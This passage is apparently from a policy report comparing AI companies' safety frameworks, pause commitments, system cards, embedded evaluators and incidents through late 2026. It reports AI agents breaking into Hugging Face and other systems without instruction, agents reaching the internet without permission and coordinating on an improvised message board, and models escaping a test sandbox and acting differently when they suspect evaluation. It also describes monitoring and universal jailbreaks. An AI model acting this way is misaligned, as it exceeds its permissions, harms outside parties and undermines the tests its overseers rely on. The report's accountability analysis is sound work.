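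Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the most precisely defined of these, but it also shows how hard it is to be precise. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, the combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach by adding that constant or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI.

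Within four months, Anthropic still declared that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. It did so in a stock-market filing on 10 November, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction.

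Crossing this threshold mostly means more work for Anthropic, which plans ambitious security projects, full logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' tendencies. The policy does not require Anthropic to stop developing models simply because it has crossed the threshold.

### One biological risk at Anthropic and xAI

If a new model could guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon, the two companies would have the following obligations.

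| | Anthropic, July 2026 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | None for the model's ability; stronger safeguards apply when a user shows intent to develop or use such weapons |
| Protections | Filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, access controls, attack testing, bug bounties and security controls | Refusal training, instructions to the model, and filters, "as appropriate" |
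| Condition for going ahead | No automatic bar; a duty to delay only in certain competitive situations | xAI must judge the risk acceptable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named |
| Publication | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model | xAI documents its results but doesn't promise to publish them |

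Anthropic's policy names Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' prompts and Claude's answers, which gives outsiders something specific to check. Replacing them with a filter that testers could bypass more easily would break that policy. xAI, by contrast, could weaken its filters and still maintain that they were appropriate.

Anthropic has a second, higher biological threshold. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need to develop a new weapon with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic then has to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and share recommendations with policymakers. It also recommends that every developer at this point be able to withstand well-resourced attacks,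 including attempts to steal the model, but it doesn't guarantee that it will meet this standard itself.

xAI used to be more specific. In the version dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) listed the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon that it would block, such as getting round supply controls. It also set a number. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. If the test had 200 such questions and Grok answered 12 of them, or 6 percent, xAI could not have released it under that rule. Under the June framework the company could look at the same result and decide that the risk was acceptable.

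At least one of the numerical limits that xAI dropped was weak. The December limit for loss of control required only a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure. The weapons limit was better, although outsiders couldn't see the test questions.

In December, xAI relied on ordinary refusals to guard against cyberattacks, because outside tests had found its models weaker than a human professional. By June, it was warning that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help, and it had added filters and monitoring. The document that described these changes also removed xAI's only two numerical limits.

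### Who decides, and who can check them

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decisions on development and release. They then send each decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission. The trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. These checks are more than most companies promise, but management needs approval from the board and the trust only if a decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk.

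A board committee at OpenAI oversees the process, but the company's leaders can still override the Safety Advisory Group. Google DeepMind's arrangements are unclear, and Meta's 2025 framework left the decision to senior managers. xAI assigns each risk to a "risk owner" but doesn't identify who decides whether a model is safe enough to release. On paper, executives can overrule safety staff at the established labs too, but outsiders can more often see who would do so there.

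Anthropic also goes furthest on outside review. It promises that a third party will check each year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. If a Risk Report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need, Anthropic must also get an independent review of the report. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish its criticisms. xAI mentions outside assessments of its information security but doesn't promise an outside audit of its safety decisions.

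METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) offers some evidence of what such a review can do. METR saw evidence that the public couldn't, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought that those models might plausibly have crossed the research threshold already. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after the review appeared. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. None of the newer entrants has promised anything comparable.

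### How the promises to pause became weaker

In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A year later, it still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, Anthropic could release a model past a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place.

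Anthropic (2026) rewrote its policy in February. The new version separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Two promises to delay remain, both for models past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all competitors that have or will soon have one can make a strong case for their safety and Anthropic can't yet match them.

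This leaves out the situation that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, though it says it "would strongly consider" a pause in other cases too. Neither promise seems likely to apply soon, because several companies are now near the frontier and just one careless competitor would release Anthropic from the second.

Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one company stops while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research or influence policy. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The argument is serious, because a unilateral pause might achieve little if a competitor released an equally dangerous model a month later.

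Critics reply that a promise to stop was valuable because it would hold even when stopping was bad for business. Axios reported that the Institute's reviewers accused the companies of "moving the goalposts". The policy advocate Nathan Calvin included the abandoned commitment in a list of complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses the list and Dario Amodei's response. Amodei pointed to sacrifices the company had made, such as delaying Mythos and filtering biological questions aggressively. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's record, but outsiders can't count on a voluntary delay in advance as they could on a promise.

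Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. Now that the firm promise is gone, much depends on whether they are willing.

OpenAI's change is more subtle. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after safeguards, and to continue developing only those it rated high or lower. Under the 2025 version, these decisions instead depend on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That isn't necessarily looser, because the old ratings also took safeguards into account. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it made the change because safety would increasingly depend on having the right safeguards in the real world. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its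 Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

The bigger change in April 2025 was a new clause about competitors. The Decoder reported that OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the adjustment doesn't raise the overall level of risk. OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

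Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, was less firm than Anthropic's. If a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In 2025 it added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Meta promised in 2025 to stop developing a model that reached critical risk. The Institute's reviewers think Meta has since weakened its commitments too, but Axios reports their verdict without giving the wording that changed, so the charge is better documented for Anthropic and OpenAI.

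The gap between the two groups has narrowed as the established labs have moved towards the position of companies that never promised to pause. Some established labs must still publish their reasoning when they go ahead rather than pause, while the newer entrants do not have to.

### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI has the most detailed method for scoring these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 scores, it gives a supporting quotation, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

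SaferAI's criteria fall into four areas. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including unfamiliar ones. Risk analysis covers how much danger the company will accept and how it measures that danger. Risk treatment covers the protections, and governance covers who is responsible and who checks. For risk analysis, SaferAI wants each capability threshold paired with a required level of protection, such as how much a filter must block once the model can do a certain task.

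Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, and Anthropic's score was only two thirds of that.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
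| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The governance scores are the most damning, because a company can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough. Only Anthropic described anything like a dedicated executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the best practices in risk analysis add up to only 28 percent, though that may be because nobody yet knows how to do it well. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

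The results also give reason to doubt that experienced researchers produce good frameworks. Cohere came last, although one of its founders helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its score may partly reflect its framework's different purpose, since METR notes that the framework emphasises risks in particular fields of use rather than only catastrophes.

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its framework and xAI removed its numerical limits, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to the current versions. The closest equivalent for the current versions is the safety frameworks domain in the July 2026 index.

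### How long each company took

The table compares the companies by the number of whole calendar months between each company's first frontier model and its first framework. A company's first frontier model is its first at GPT-4's level, as given earlier. For companies without a framework, the count runs to June 2026.

| Company | First model at GPT-4's level | First framework | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
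| Anthropic | March 2024 | September 2023 | 6 months early |
| Google DeepMind | February 2024 | May 2024 | 3 |
| xAI | August 2024 | February 2025 (draft) | 6 |
| Meta | July 2024 | February 2025 | 7 |
| OpenAI | March 2023 | December 2023 | 9 |
| Z.ai | September 2025 | None | At least 9 |
| DeepSeek | December 2024 | None | At least 18 |
| Alibaba Cloud | September 2024 | None | At least 21 |
| Mistral | July 2024 | None | At least 23 |

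xAI does surprisingly well here, ahead of Meta and OpenAI. But its first framework was only a draft, in which xAI (2025) applied the rules to future models that it hadn't begun developing, and promised an update within three months. The update, by xAI (2025), came six months later, in August. Measured to that version, xAI took 12 months, longer than any established lab.

OpenAI's nine-month delay in publishing a framework looks worse than it should, because no company had published one that it could copy when it released GPT-4. Whether Anthropic was early depends on which model counts as its first frontier model. If it is the first Claude, released in March 2023, Anthropic published its framework six months late instead of six months early.

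Meta and xAI both published their frameworks in February 2025. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised frameworks in time for a summit in Paris that month. That deadline probably explains the timing better than anything about the two companies' research staffs.

### Where comparing documents goes wrong

A long framework can oblige a company to do less than a short one. xAI promises in a single sentence to proceed with developing or releasing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Read literally, this is a firmer promise to stop than anything still in Anthropic's policy, which has an appendix on when a delay would and wouldn't be required. But xAI alone decides what is acceptable and doesn't have to explain the decision publicly. Anthropic's extra detail is valuable mainly because it lets outsiders notice when the company changes its mind or falls short.

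Nonbinding goals can be useful for the same reason. Anthropic calls the targets in its safety roadmap public goals rather than hard commitments. One was to develop, by January 2027, an internal method of bypassing its biological and chemical weapons filters that was at least as effective as the combined efforts of all its bug bounty participants. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached that goal in October 2026. Anthropic assessed its own work, but it is easier to hold a company to a dated target with a stated test than to a promise of appropriate safeguards.

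The law may also encourage vagueness. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, so a company's lawyers have a reason to prefer "may" to "will". Readers can't tell from the text alone whether a framework that became vaguer after 2025 reflects legal caution or less care about safety.

A framework also needs people to carry it out, and its text can stay the same even if the team responsible is disbanded. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied the report.

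A company with no published framework may still do safety work. DeepSeek or Alibaba could test its models for dangerous knowledge and keep the results private, and Chinese developers have made voluntary safety commitments in China. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give regulators a framework for models that pose the most serious risks. European officials may therefore have a Mistral framework that the public has not seen.

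## Checking what each company tested and published at release

When a company releases a model, outsiders get their first chance to check whether it ran the tests it promised in its safety framework. The simplest way is to keep a table with a row for each major model. Each row should show whether the company published a system card, how many days after release it did so, which dangerous capabilities the card covered, and who outside the company tested the model and on what terms.

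### Deciding what to count

Companies now release models in stages, which makes it hard to count the days between a model's release and the publication of its card. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026 and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "in the coming days". It's best to count from the first day that any outside customer could use the model. Otherwise a company can make a late card look on time by calling its first release a preview.

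The date on a card can also mislead. Google DeepMind's list, *Model cards*, gives the date when the company last updated each card. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that date is 27 June 2025, but Google published the first version on 16 April, so anyone relying on the list would overestimate the delay in publication by ten weeks. A change log avoids this problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, dated 9 June, opens with a list of corrections the company made two days later, including fixes to charts that carried the wrong model's name.

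The record should also show which model the company tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, for example, didn't cover GPT-5.4 Pro. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 relied partly on the company's earlier assessment of Fable 5, because Opus 5 was no more capable overall. That's reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound, but it isn't the same as running a full set of new tests.

A reader can count a card's pages by subject, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) does. Anthropic's 2025 card for its Opus and Sonnet models had 122 pages, of which 36 covered severe risks and only two covered external evaluations. Page counts quickly show how much of a card rests on the company's own work, but they don't measure quality.

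### The record for recent flagship models

| Company | Model and release date | Days until first card | Risks covered | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November 2026 | 0 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | UK AISI, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur Research |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | 0 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | UK AISI |
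| Anthropic | Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 0 | Biological and chemical, cyber, automated AI research, misalignment | UK AISI, METR, Frontier Design |
| Anthropic | Fable 5, June 2026 | 0 | Biological and chemical, misalignment, among others | Center for AI Safety (part of one biology test) |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon, announced 30 September 2026 | 13 at most | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
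| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 0 | Biological and other weapons, cyber, AI research, manipulation, some misalignment | Used, but not named |
| Meta | Muse Wonder, 12 October 2026 | 1 at most | Biological and chemical, cyber, loss of control | None named in the launch post |
| xAI | Grok 4.7, 21 September 2026 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| xAI | Grok 4.5, July 2026 | Disputed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
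| DeepSeek | V3.2, December 2025 | Same week | None reported | None reported |

"Not confirmed" shouldn't count against a company until someone has checked the company's own files. The record also has gaps for Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4 and the latest models from Mistral, Z.ai and Alibaba. The best available guide to the last three companies is the July index, whose reviewers gave each of them an F for risk assessment.

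OpenAI and Anthropic have the fullest entries. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the company rated the model Critical for cyber capabilities and High for biological and chemical ones. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to outsiders after rating it High for AI self-improvement. Disclosing such ratings lets outsiders check whether the company then applied the safeguards that its framework requires.

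Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) is the source for who the outside testers of Fable 5.2 were. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, is also dated the day of that model's release.

Meta published a card for Muse Wonder at launch, but not everything it had promised. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) reports that Meta couldn't rule out that the model reached its high-risk threshold for chemical and biological misuse without safeguards, but judged the remaining risk moderate or lower with them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) said a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon". The record should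 list the card separately from the full report, which readers needed most on the day Meta began selling access.

xAI has shown that it can produce a reasonably broad card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. For Grok 4.7, xAI claimed record results on two benchmarks that test whether a model blocks malicious biology and hacking requests, as Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reported. Those benchmarks measure refusals. They don't show how much help the model could give to someone who got past them.

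### Disputes over missing and late cards

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying the model was "not a frontier model" (Fortune, 2025). This explanation is partly reasonable, since a company can't be expected to write a long report on every minor variant. But OpenAI alone decided what counted as a frontier model, and developers were going to build products on GPT-4.1 regardless. Soon afterwards, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a page where it updates some test results between system cards. The hub was a response to claims that the company wasn't taking safety seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. It is only a modest improvement because OpenAI still chooses which results to publish there.

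Google's case was worse, because nobody disputed that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a frontier model. Google launched it in late March 2025 and called it the company's most capable model yet. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had not published a model card. The first card came out a week later, about three weeks after launch. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series was generally available, and that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". By Google's account, a preview didn't need the full documentation, but the public could already use this one, so the delay covered the period when outsiders knew least about the model.

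In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit and of refusing to confirm whether government bodies had tested Gemini 2.5. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had examined the model, according to Fortune (2025). If so, Google had done better testing than its documents suggested, and could have avoided part of the dispute by adding a sentence about the outside testing to the model card.

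Google did better with its next generation of models. It published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered four areas of severe risk and exploratory work on misalignment. But thezvi complained that Google still didn't name its outside testers, who could have confirmed its basic account if named.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, about six weeks later. In it, xAI says that it is committed to reducing risks through both evaluations and safeguards. The card shows that xAI did test the model, but customers had to go weeks without seeing the results. Six weeks was a longer wait than for Google's first Gemini 2.5 card, though Google's was thinner.

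DeepSeek published a model card for V3.2 in December 2025, but *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, found no mention in it of safety testing before release. Transformer acknowledged that DeepSeek might have run tests and kept the results private, and DeepSeek didn't offer an explanation that would settle whether it had. Transformer also thought that V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. Its main objection was that a company can't recall an open-weight model after discovering a danger. That seems right, and it makes testing before release more important for DeepSeek than for a company that can switch its model off.

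By 2026 these disputes concerned legal requirements as well as voluntary commitments. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that xAI may have broken California's SB 53 by releasing Grok 4.5 without the transparency report the law requires, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI also faced a claim that it had breached SB 53 early in the year. Both claims are allegations unless the state or a court confirms them.

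Four disputes from 2025 and 2026 concern late or missing documents at a named frontier release. Three of them involve Google, an established lab, or xAI, a newer company. The established labs do better in the latest releases, but as recently as spring 2025 two of them were skipping or postponing reports.

### The terms of outside testing

A card with five outside testers can still offer weak evidence if they had only two days and a heavily restricted model. The first thing to check is which version they received. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI tested the model without the protections against cyberattacks that OpenAI built into the public version. This is the right way to find out what the model can do if its protections fail, but it doesn't show what an ordinary customer can get from it. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos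 5.2* reports that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testers who work on a stronger version are more likely to overstate the released model's danger than to miss it.

Testing a model before release gives the company a chance to address problems before customers can exploit them. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 publicly in July 2026, AISI found universal jailbreaks for its cyber capabilities "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's refusals on many different requests. OpenAI says that before the public release it dealt with the ones AISI found.

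The US government had asked OpenAI to limit the first release to trusted partners while officials assessed the model, so OpenAI deserves only part of the credit for that pause. In August, OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment, under security measures that OpenAI would set, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

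Outside testing is most useful when the results can differ from the company's own. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's high-level biology tests. But Sequitur Research found large improvements in its own evaluation, and SecureBio found both gains and losses, as thezvi reports. OpenAI published all these results in the model's card. Someone who saw only the company's tests would have concluded that the biological risk had hardly changed.

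None of this is possible when a company doesn't name its testers. The AI Agent Index, a database hosted at MIT, records in its Gemini entry that Google mentioned outside testers without identifying them. In December 2025 several evaluators, including METR and Transluce, launched a forum to set common standards. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, covers the minimum independence, access and transparency an evaluation should have, according to Transformer. A release record could note whether an evaluation met the standard.

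### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who receives only a finished model can't see how the company trained it or what happened during internal use. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* could follow a model through development, question staff and look for problems that never appear in a system card.

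Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. It is voluntary and much weaker than a promise of employee-level access. A company could satisfy it with a short review of one model. xAI is the only newer company that signed, which isn't surprising, since the other four newer companies aren't American.

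The arrangements announced by late November were all at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with employee-level access; no company veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Narrow access; needs permission to publish |
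| Anthropic | Faculty, owned by Accenture | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Early stage, with limited access and publication rights |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Selected model versions and training records; METR sets priorities within that run |
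| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic has the strongest stated terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with them. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, so these terms may partly result from hard bargaining.

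Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that even this is enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, while METR has six people to read Anthropic's internal documents and design its own tests. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said. He's probably right that they will miss things, but their access can still help them find problems that a system card would not reveal.

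Anthropic named Accenture as the first embedded evaluator, funds its work directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture clearly does not meet that standard, so METR's work at Anthropic is much better evidence of independent scrutiny, although Anthropic could describe both as embedded evaluation.

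OpenAI ran a small pilot review before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they couldn't independently reveal what OpenAI had removed, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo's later terms are less restrictive. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish information from employee conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

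Those terms come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. The engagements are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but got one training run. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord requires so little.

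A dispute over firings at OpenAI has made the critics more suspicious. In October, the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with outside assessors. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if employees now think that talking to evaluators could get them fired, the evaluators will learn less, regardless of what their contracts allow.

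### Long cards with weak tests, and tests that nobody published

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, proposes that a reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a test result to a claim about safety, then to the protections and the risk that remains. By this standard, a candid and detailed card can still fail if the company never explains how its results led to its decision. This is a better standard than a score with points for each risk covered and each outside tester, which would reward companies for the length of their cards.

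In one part of Anthropic's biology trial for Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants working on a task about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have finished it within 16 hours without the model, but none of the submitted reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't reached its higher biological threshold. thezvi agreed with the decision but wanted to know what result would have changed it. Without that information, readers can't check the conclusion, even if they know a lot about the trial.

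The models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running code), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement could come from the model recognising the test. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic acknowledged this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of such awareness than its predecessor.

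The length of a model card doesn't reliably show how good the testing was. Google had government testers evaluate Gemini 2.5 Pro but wouldn't confirm it for months. A researcher comparing the companies' conduct should therefore record undisclosed testing as unknown, not absent. A hospital or bank choosing a model has less reason to give a company the benefit of the doubt, because it can't rely on results it isn't allowed to see. Outsiders can provide some of the missing information by running their own tests, as the organisation Concordia did with a safety evaluation of DeepSeek that thezvi noted in early December 2026.

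## Comparing incidents and the companies' responses

A release record covers what a company chose to test and publish, but not what happens when a model does damage that nobody planned for. There were many such cases in 2026. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and xAI's Grok produced sexualised pictures of real people on an enormous scale. We can learn very little about which group of companies is safer by counting these cases, so it's more useful to ask the same questions about each one.

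### What to record about an incident

Incidents should be compared first by severity. The monitor behind OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) sorts AI cases into incidents, which did harm, and hazards, which could have. These categories are too broad for comparing companies, because a stolen password and a fake nude picture of a child would both count as incidents. It's better to separate trouble that stayed inside the company, damage to other people's systems or data, and harm to people. The comparison should also consider how many people or systems were affected and whether anyone can undo the harm, since a picture that thousands of strangers have downloaded can't be recalled the way a company can replace its passwords in an afternoon.

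The next detail to record is who noticed the problem. If the company found it, its monitoring works at least some of the time. If a victim or an outside researcher found it first, the monitoring was too slow or didn't exist.

Disclosure delays should be measured from both the day of the incident and the day the company found out. A company that takes 80 days to notice a break-in and tells the victim the next day has a monitoring problem. The total delay is the same if the company notices the next day and then keeps quiet for 80 days, but better software won't fix that because the problem is a lack of candour.

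The last entry is what the company changed and what it gave up to do so. Stopping a training run or holding back a finished model is better evidence that a company intends to learn from its mistakes than a promise is, because it costs money and gives competitors time to catch up.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

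The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* notes that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, and that no one had told the models to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data, along with credentials for its messaging platform. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and into OpenAI's own research systems. The damage seems small compared with what that access would have allowed.

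The main intrusion began on 11 July. An alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The disclosure came ten days after the intrusion began, but OpenAI acted quickly after the alert, disclosing within two days.

The two-day figure understates OpenAI's delay. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The delay was 56 days if counted from 26 May, the date OpenAI gives for the first such internet access. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the leaders who dealt with it didn't know that the message board existed or what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. This counts against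 the idea that research depth protects a company, because OpenAI's staff spotted the problem but the information didn't reach those who could have stopped the tests.

METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of what staff saw in May therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

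OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitoring with this incident in mind, so the estimate may be a poor guide to how well the monitoring would catch a different one.

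### The Medicare portal

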